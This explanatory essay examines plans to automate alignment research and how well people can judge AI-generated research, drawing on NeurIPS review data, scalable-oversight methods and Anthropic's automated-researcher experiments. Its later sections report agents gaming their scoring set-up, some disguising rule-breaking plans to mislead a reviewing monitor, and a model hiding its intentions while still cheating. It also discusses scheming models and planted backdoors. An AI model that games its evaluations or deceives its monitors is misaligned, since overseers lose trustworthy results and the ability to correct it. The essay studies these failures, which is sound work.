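# Debate as a way to judge AI-generated alignment research

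## What is the plan to automate alignment research, and who judges the results?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Until about 2025, people did nearly all of it. Several AI developers now plan to have AI systems do most of it while people judge the results. An AI system that proposes, carries out or writes up alignment research with little human help is called an automated alignment researcher. Some of its output will be hard for a person to judge. One proposed aid is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge and training rewards the winner.

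Much of the work is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing code, training models and measuring how often they deceive. Other parts are closer to argument, such as deciding how well good behaviour in a test predicts behaviour outside it. The work also has to be redone as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, writes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) that methods that work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow".

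The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps developers build more capable AI, and in the other, it helps people handle more capable AI safely. If AI labour drives the first loop while the second depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, the humans will probably run out of time. Carlsmith grants that they might not if the problem needs little work or developers hold back. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe the same bottleneck in their own work, where a person slowly proposes a method, runs the experiment and checks that the fix works in other settings.

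### From a blog post to company policy

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the plan its best-known form in a 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is an AI good and safe enough at alignment research to advance the field faster than humans alone. Its builders would need to align only this AI, which would then help align the next, rather than solve alignment for every future system. Leike thought it need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He also assumed that people find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one.

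Leike acknowledged that an AI that can run alignment experiments can also run other machine-learning experiments, and might speed up general AI progress more than alignment research. A commenter on the post warned that overseeing the work could be very hard because it is hard to tell what counts as progress.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) set out three lines of work: training AI on human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate AI, and training AI to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing what AI systems produced. The company acknowledged that the whole approach could fail because the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

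OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. The team gave itself four years to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over that period.

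Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he expected AI to replace tasks one by one, rather than people one by one. By his arithmetic, the same staff could do about 100 times as much research if AI did 99% of the tasks, and about 1,000 times as much if it did 99.9%. He also argued that alignment would gain more from automation than the rest of AI research, because its community is smaller. That holds only if alignment gets a larger share of the AI labour than it has of the human labour, since a tenfold boost to both fields would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Under this plan computing power does the work of staff, so the 20% pledge was in effect a commitment of labour to alignment research.

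OpenAI never gave its alignment team anything close to the 20% of computing power it had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and one said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond, but Leike wrote publicly on leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

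### What the developers say in 2026

OpenAI continued with the plan after the Superalignment team ended. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, some months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving the whole alignment problem. This would be a general researcher, which OpenAI says could also work on alignment.

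In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), puts building this automated researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" first among the company's priorities. He adds that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear the process OpenAI hopes to use, in which AI models design their own successors.

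In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, now at Anthropic, restates the goal as building a model that is as good as his own team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do that research well. He says Claude already writes almost all the team's research code and does most of the reading of model transcripts. He is less optimistic about hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion for success and on which competent experts may disagree. His team worked on them for much of 2025 and made little progress. The plan also depends on a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Anthropic has tried this step by having Claude Sonnet 5 look for fixes to alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8.

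AISI both backs and criticizes the plan to automate alignment research. Its Alignment Project has £27 million for outside research, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, and chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. AISI would like someone to build, among other things, a benchmark for judging research advice. Its researchers have also written one of the more detailed accounts of how automated alignment could go wrong.

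### One turn of the cycle

Suppose an AI proposes a lie detector for the next model, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and flags false statements. Copies of the AI write the code, assemble true and false statements, train the detector and report that it catches 95% of the lies. Someone then has to decide whether the result is sound and, harder still, whether lies produced on request in a test resemble the lies a dangerous model would tell. Developers can use a favourable verdict as a training reward, so that later versions of the AI produce more work like this. They can also cite the detector when arguing that the next model is safe to release.

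The AISI account, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, repeats this cycle over generations. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, work on how to align Agent N+1. Their final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence together of how likely the next system is to be safe. The authors write it as a probability:

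P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Agent 0 must not be scheming, since a schemer could sabotage everything after it. Each step must also be small enough that every agent is able to align its successor.

Anthropic has run the inner part of the cycle. For *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of how to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher. Each copy had its own workspace, and all of them had a shared forum, storage for code and access to a server that scored their ideas. The copies proposed methods, ran experiments, posted findings and worked out what to try next. Methods were judged mostly by a score, which measured how much of the gap between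 the weak model's performance and the strong model's best they closed. People still had to inspect the entries, because some copies raised the score by gaming the set-up. Anthropic chose this problem because results could be scored this way, and says most alignment problems have no such measure.

### Where judging enters

Judgments of AI-generated alignment research provide the training signal, guide the choice of research direction and inform the decision to deploy. A mistaken judgment has different consequences in each case.

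Leike told Filan that the training signal would come from a person's judgment of a suggested next step, so nobody would need to wait years to learn whether a project had succeeded. The person would ask whether the step seemed better than anything they could have thought of, and the answer would serve as the reward. The judge's mistakes carry over into training because the AI learns to produce whatever the judge tends to approve, and the errors that remain are the ones the judge tends to miss.

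Choosing a direction means deciding which lines of research deserve people and computing power, and whether the whole programme is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People still choose the direction at OpenAI. The company reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote between January and August 2026. Even when the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, researchers had stepped in at least once more than half the time. A bad choice of direction mostly wastes time, but time may be short, which is why the plan exists.

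The decision to deploy rests on the overall safety assessment, and OpenAI says people make this decision too. In most sciences, a wrong conclusion gets corrected when later experiments fail. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error.

Who does the judging also changes over time. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people set the targets and assemble the safety assessment from evidence that AIs helped to gather. Later, AIs invent the metrics and research programmes and draft the assessments, and people act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. But AIs make judgments even in the early stage. An AI that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report,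 and the person reading the report may never see those decisions.

### Aids for the judge

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. They are needed because of a limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training AI assistants. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. This works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, the model may learn to produce answers that please its raters, whether or not those answers are good.

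Recursive reward modelling extends the method in steps. Developers train assistants on tasks that people can rate, let people use those assistants to rate harder tasks, and repeat. In OpenAI's example, a rater who does not know a book can check a summary of it with the help of chapter summaries that a model wrote. In another test, on summaries written to answer a question, people found 50% more flaws on average when they had critical comments from a model. Summaries are a favorable case, though, because a doubtful rater can always go back to the text.

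In debate, two AIs argue against each other before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's errors. AISI's research agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025), describes the aim as a game in which the winning strategy is to give honest and accurate answers. If that works, the judge can skip most of a long piece of research and rule on the one step the AIs dispute. According to the agenda, theory has not yet shown that honest answers win in general.

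### An alignment MVP is not a hand-off

All of these aids still rely on a person to check the research. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. His MVP must perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, which is a higher bar than the 2022 post set, but its safety may still depend on human supervision. That supervision need not slow the work down much, because people could read the research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

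Leike told Filan that humans should always stay in the loop somehow, even long after they have stopped understanding everything the AI does. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine goes further and gives AIs primary responsibility for the research once they outperform humans at every relevant task. The two approaches are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In the later stage of that plan, people still read each safety assessment before a release and formally remain the judges, but the assessments increasingly use concepts and structures that they do not recognise.

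## Why would judging research be easier than producing it?

Automating alignment research saves human labour only if people can judge a piece of research with much less effort than it takes to produce one. Leike gave his fullest defence of that assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which he wrote while at OpenAI. The argument has three steps:

1. In many domains, evaluating a piece of work is easier than generating it.
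2. Alignment research is probably one of those domains.
3. So people who spend their time evaluating AI-generated research can direct more of it than they could do themselves.

Leike thinks the third step holds even if the AI is a slightly worse researcher than the people judging it. He has no direct evidence for the second step. He thinks his examples from other domains strongly suggest it, but writes that they don't imply it. His case for it therefore depends heavily on how closely alignment research resembles those examples.

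### The examples

Leike starts with formal problems. Computer scientists call a problem "in P" if a computer can solve it quickly, and "in NP" if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Take a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables. Finding values that make it true may mean searching through 2^100 combinations, but checking one combination takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are easier to check than to solve. But the formula defines exactly what counts as a solution, and research rarely has such an exact standard. Checking is also only easier when there is a solution to check. If no combination works, there may be no short way to show that. Many safety claims are similar because they say that something doesn't exist, such as a hidden flaw in a training method.

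Sports and games support a weaker claim, that people can recognise skill they don't have. Spectators who could never play professional football can still tell who is winning, and Leike argues that competitions would be dull otherwise. But those spectators rely heavily on the scoreboard. Judging a half-finished research project is more like judging a chess position mid-game, which Leike says can be difficult.

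Leike's next example is consumer products. A buyer can compare two smartphones far more easily than she could build one, even on vague qualities such as how nice they are to hold. He also gives a counterexample, nutritional supplements. Buyers need expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether a pill contains what is listed on its label, and low-quality products often flood the market. A safety technique for a future AI looks more like the supplement than the phone, because its value depends on how a system that nobody has built yet will behave.

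Jobs are another example. If judging an employee's work took as long as doing it, no company could afford to judge it, and promotions and firings would be close to random. Leike doesn't claim that employers judge perfectly. The example shows that a quick, noisy evaluation can be worth having, although an employer also sees what an employee achieves over several years. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) was less sure about harder cases. For instance, he did not know whether anyone has a good system for telling good economic policy from bad.

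Academic research is the closest comparison, and Leike concedes that evaluating it is "notoriously difficult". Non-experts typically decide what gets funded, and a lot of low-quality work gets funded. He bases his case that judging research is easier than producing it on some numbers from a conference.

### What the NeurIPS committees agreed on

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 10% of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees to see how often they would reach the same decision. By Leike's figures, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the top-rated ones. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write but only 12 to review (four reviews of three hours each), and he calls the agreement rate "incredibly high" for so little effort.

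The 77% matches the organisers' own report. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, found that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. But the conference rejects most papers, so two committees would often agree even if they chose at random. If each accepts a fraction p of the papers, the expected agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

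Random choice would produce 62.5% agreement at an acceptance rate of 25%, and 64.9% at the actual average of 22.7%. The committees agreed about 12 percentage points more often than that, so they had roughly a third less disagreement than random choice would produce.

The 94% is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Leike doesn't explain where it comes from, but the organisers' counts give almost the same number. NeurIPS marks its best papers as orals or spotlights. One committee picked 29 papers for that status and the other picked 25, with only 3 papers on both lists. The committees agreed on 94.6% of the 882 papers, mainly because neither picked 831 of them. Random lists of the same lengths would agree on 94.1%. The table compares the observed figures with chance figures calculated from the same counts.

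| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees made the same accept-or-reject decision | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Both made the same decision on oral or spotlight status | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| The second committee also accepted a paper that the first accepted | 49.4% | 22.7% |
| The second committee also gave top status to a paper that the first rated that highly | about 11% | about 3% |

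Leike also says the committees agreed much more than OpenAI's own raters, who agree with one another 70–80% of the time. If those raters were choosing between two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their disagreement was 40–60% lower than chance. That is a larger reduction than the conference committees achieved.

The reviews were still informative. A second committee was about twice as likely to accept a paper the first had accepted as to accept a random one. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers, and in 48% of answers to a follow-up survey, respondents said the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. That kind of disagreement is more worrying for safety research. The organisers' later paper, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*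 (2023), estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

Two committees could also agree by counting each paper's references, and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) make this point in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, which revisits a similar experiment they ran at the 2014 conference. After correcting for how lenient each reviewer was, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. When they checked seven years later, review scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

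Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a flawed measure of quality. But if the same pattern holds for alignment research, human judges could reject weak proposals but would struggle to rank the rest. That would be a problem for Leike's earlier suggestion to sample a million alignment ideas from a model and take the best.

### The exceptions Leike grants

Some tasks are harder to evaluate than to generate. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. When Leike raised cryptography in his talk, an audience member answered that digital signatures work the other way, because they are very hard to forge and anyone can verify them. Even within one field, whether evaluation is easier than generation can depend on the details of the task.

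Another exception, which bears more directly on AI-generated research, is work designed to deceive. Go programs that play better than any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Leike imagines a malicious AI that writes training code and plants a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss the flaw. Leike thinks such work might still be easier to evaluate than to generate, but he doesn't argue for it.

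The other is code that nobody can safely run because it might break out of its test environment. Programmers usually judge code partly by running it. Leike accepts that when they can't, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given interesting behaviour.

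Leike discusses a similar case from biology. Suppose an AI can predict how a drug will affect the body but can't explain its prediction. People couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without trials, and the trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. Human judges, even with an equally capable AI to help, would then be no better at evaluating drugs than the AI was at designing them. Leike would throw out whatever the AI can't support with evidence. That loses some good work, but he thinks the loss is acceptable for an automated alignment researcher because it doesn't have to compete in a market.

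Conceptual research may be an exception too, and critics of the plan emphasize this point most. Leike's own post says that the alignment community "largely disagrees" about whether any conceptual piece is real progress. He concludes that researchers should prefer work with a measurable result.

### How much easier does it have to be?

The strong version of Leike's claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Wrongly rejecting good proposals matters less, because people can always use computing power to generate more. If the strong version were true, ordinary training on human feedback would be enough to build an alignment MVP. Leike thinks it is probably false, though he is unsure whether it is false for the first systems that can do useful alignment research. He relies on the weak version, which is that people with AI help are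 better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

The weak claim may be enough to provide a training signal, but it only compares two abilities, and both could be poor. Leike told Filan that research being easier to evaluate than to do doesn't mean it is easy to evaluate. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposals is sound, and that a judge who is good by most standards accepts 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, she accepts 90 sound ones and 495 unsound ones, so about 85% of what she accepts is unsound. For 90% of the accepted proposals to be sound, she could accept only about 1 in 1,000 of the unsound ones.

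A high error rate may be tolerable in exploratory research, because other AIs can follow up the accepted ideas and drop the ones that fail. Mistakes in deciding to deploy a new system may not be correctable afterwards, so the plan needs something close to the strong claim for the research behind that decision. Leike's rule of discarding anything that people can't rigorously evaluate is one way to meet that standard, provided that the judges can tell when they can't evaluate something.

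One sceptic grants that evaluation is very likely at least somewhat easier than generation, but doubts that the advantage is large enough to change how much alignment research people can automate. If checking takes a fraction f of the time needed to do the work, people who only check can direct 1/f times as much work as they could do themselves. Leike's figures of 12 hours of checking for 1,000 hours of work give a factor of about 83. If a safety-critical paper that takes 1,000 hours to produce needs 500 hours of checking, the factor is only 2. The hundredfold gain that Leike has described elsewhere requires checking to take no more than 1% of the time.

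The conference figures probably understate how much work checking takes. The 12 hours exclude the authors' replies and the committee's discussions, and reviewers mostly take the reported experiments on trust. A dozen hours may be enough to recognise a sloppy paper, but people building on automated research would need to know whether a respectable-looking method works, and that can take a field months or years to find out.

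### If nobody could judge alignment research

Leike has a fallback argument for anyone who still doubts the second step. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to generate, purely human research would be in trouble too. A person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else that the solution was any good, so every developer of advanced AI would have to find it independently. In his talk, Leike said this would mean waiting "for everyone to have the same alignment ideas", which struck him as weird.

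I think this argument works against someone who says nobody can evaluate alignment research at all but still wants to leave it to humans.

The argument that judging research is easier than producing it is weaker for AI-generated research than for human research. People make honest mistakes in their proposals, but they rarely write unsound proposals designed to look sound, and readers can consider an author's track record. Training an AI on human approval selects for whatever looks good to the judge. Evaluation could therefore be reliable enough for human proposals and still fail on AI-generated ones.

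### AI critiques as an aid to the judge

The weak claim assumes that AI help improves human judgment. Leike expects this because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. A programmer may read past a bug, but if a model names the line and gives an input that makes the program fail, she can check for herself. In his talk, Leike described recursive reward modelling in numbered levels. People judge level-one tasks unaided, and level-two tasks with an assistant trained on level one. Level-two supervision would give people all the alignment research that is free of flaws they could confirm if an assistant pointed them out. Leike said a core difficulty is knowing which level a task is on, and so when to trust the assistant.

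His main evidence was the OpenAI experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries with a model's help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise some aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to find flaws with or without the model's critiques. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading, and the critiques also raised the rate at which readers found the planted flaw by 50%. Most of the flaws that people reported with help came directly from the critiques.

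The experiment counted the flaws people found, not how often they reached the right overall verdict. Leike called the result surprisingly strong, since the task wasn't hard for humans and the model wasn't superhuman, but he wondered whether the raters had not been very careful.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models point out the flaws they can detect. They compared a model's ability to tell flawed answers from good ones with its ability to describe the flaws. A large gap would mean the model has relevant knowledge that never reaches the judge. They found no clear evidence that the gap closed as models grew. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small but was worried that it didn't shrink.

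Filan also worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, who would then use them to train further critics. Leike agreed that this was a key problem and proposed deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight catches it. He also described a preliminary test in which people who couldn't code tried to find problems in code with an AI's help, but didn't know what to ask.

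AI critics have improved a lot since 2022. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the field, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct, and the AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than the human ones did. One of the experts found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought the human reviews made points that come only from years of experience.

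The same overview describes a test in which an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 37 papers written by AI agents. More than half of the accepted papers contained fabricated or unsupported claims. This test is closer to the plan, in which AIs write both the research and the critiques.

Whether better critiques lead to better human verdicts depends on how people use them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly. People were relying on the AI, and an overseer is most needed where the AI is wrong. A second form of help, in which people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this difference. However, on questions the AI had answered correctly,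 people scored 25.1 points lower than with the first form.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites two recent studies which found that the main limit was how the help is designed and which cases go to a person, rather than raw human accuracy. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a small feasibility study that a detailed AI critique covers a lot of evidence but also influences which issues people attend to. Judges who read the same critique may therefore agree more often without being more accurate.

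The most encouraging recent result comes from law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing requests for a default judgment, a ruling a court can make when the defendant doesn't respond. People working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they had to check, but with its help they did better than the AI alone on most of them. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught the majority, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt. The reviewers were checking a fixed list of requirements, and the researchers could mark each answer as right or wrong.

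## Which alignment research can be checked by measurement or proof?

Alignment researchers rarely have a checklist like the one those legal reviewers worked from. How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can check it, and he worries most about the kind they can check only by thinking and arguing.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

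In "number-go-up" research, researchers check whether a precise metric improved. Much of AI development works this way. For example, developers measure how well a model predicts text from the internet. Some alignment work does too, as when a developer who wants a model to flatter its users less measures how often it gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, changes the training and measures again.

People judge "normal science" by asking whether an experiment was well run, whether an explanation fits the rest of the data and what it predicts, rather than by a single number. One of Carlsmith's alignment examples is an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model hid its intentions but went on cheating. Readers who disagree about what this means can run another experiment. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record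 of judging such work because they can use experiments and mathematics, where even unaided people are fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct. Fields with less access to either do worse. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments. Alignment researchers are unusually well placed to run experiments because they can rerun a model at will and look inside it.

In "conceptual research", experiments and proofs help little when someone has to judge the work. People form a view by thinking and arguing, and nothing then shows them who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, he includes accounts of how an AI might become dangerous, attempts to define agency, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a stated setting). Disagreements in these areas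 are common and long-lasting. Philosophers agree more about which papers are good than about which answers are right. That might be enough to train an AI to write good papers, but Carlsmith still finds the level of disagreement worrying.

"Conceptual" here describes how people can check the work, not the skill it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check it with mathematics and observations, so Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research. The same idea can change category over time. He classes the 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual, but says it would have been empirical if researchers could have tested it immediately.

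### Choosing what to measure

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field by what it would take to automate each part and what the effects of automating it would be. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

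The two schemes overlap a lot, but Cotton-Barratt is more explicit about benchmarks. Researchers usually design benchmarks as part of their experiments, and he says this is often the hardest part. He still classes benchmark design as conceptual research, because developers could easily automate the rest of the experiment without automating the design. On this view, a project that looks like number-go-up begins with a conceptual step. A drop in measured flattery is an improvement only if the test questions resemble the conversations people care about, and researchers can't tell that from the score.

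Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of experiments, because it takes much the same abilities as automating AI research in general, and developers will probably build those abilities anyway. He would rather see more work on specifying what the experiments should measure.

### What agents did with a score to aim at

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with nine copies of Claude tested how far AI agents can get once somebody has chosen the number. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the main task. A small language model learned to pick the better of two chatbot replies, and made many mistakes. A larger model then had to learn the same skill from this weak teacher, without access to the correct answers. The score for each training method that the agents tried was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

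PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because they could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data in effect became practice data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

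Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. In a task that involved judging answers to maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Another trick was to change only one answer and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

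Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Testing on different data, a standard safeguard, didn't reliably help, because some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding training data also scored well on test questions from other sources.

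Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions by hand took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have. This is some of the most direct evidence for Leike's claim that evaluating alignment research is easier than generating it, although it comes from a problem chosen because its solutions can be scored. If developers train agents only on outcomes, Wen and colleagues expect the agents' ideas to be harder to verify.

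Two methods that agents had developed on the chat data transferred unevenly to maths and coding. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse. The researchers also used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the stronger methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4. The gain of half a percentage point was within the noise.

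Wen and colleagues tried only one method on the larger model, and they suspect that they implemented it too simply. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. Closing 97% of a gap between two small models is an achievement, but the plan needs methods that work on the models developers have to align.

### Ten measurable failures and 28 researchers

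Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was closer to that aim. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. That mean drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent had to improve on all of them to succeed.

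After the earlier tricks, the researchers hid the test questions from the agents and had a monitoring model approve the agents' code before they could train anything. The final test was a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The top method improved performance on it for all ten failures, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

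A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, but none of those 39 was the method reported for any failure. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent disguised a rule-breaking plan to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each set of methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The best of that many noisy results usually looks better than it is. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

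A second, fairer test compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance on which method to try seems to have added little, though humans had still chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

The scores also left out some side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. Yet the winning method reduced instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. It still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. They say their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

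They then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the score came from an automated audit, in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, and more relevant to the plan than the work on small models. However, the audit is only a proxy for behaviour in real use, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

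### Research questions without a score

Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike any it has received before. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

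They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

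Both questions are normal science in Carlsmith's sense, so people should be able to judge research on them. The agents failed to produce good research, but the judging seems to have gone well. Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections. The agents responded to those objections by adding caveats, but they needed to redesign their experiments.

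Kirgis and colleagues take this as evidence that AI can evaluate research better than it can generate it. But neither agent wrote a good paper, so they can't establish this. The agents' in-house reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it might have rejected good work too. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures. The bigger difficulty for automation may be that each verdict took days of work by someone who had already spent months on the question. A developer can't get thousands of such reviews during training, as it can with benchmark scores.

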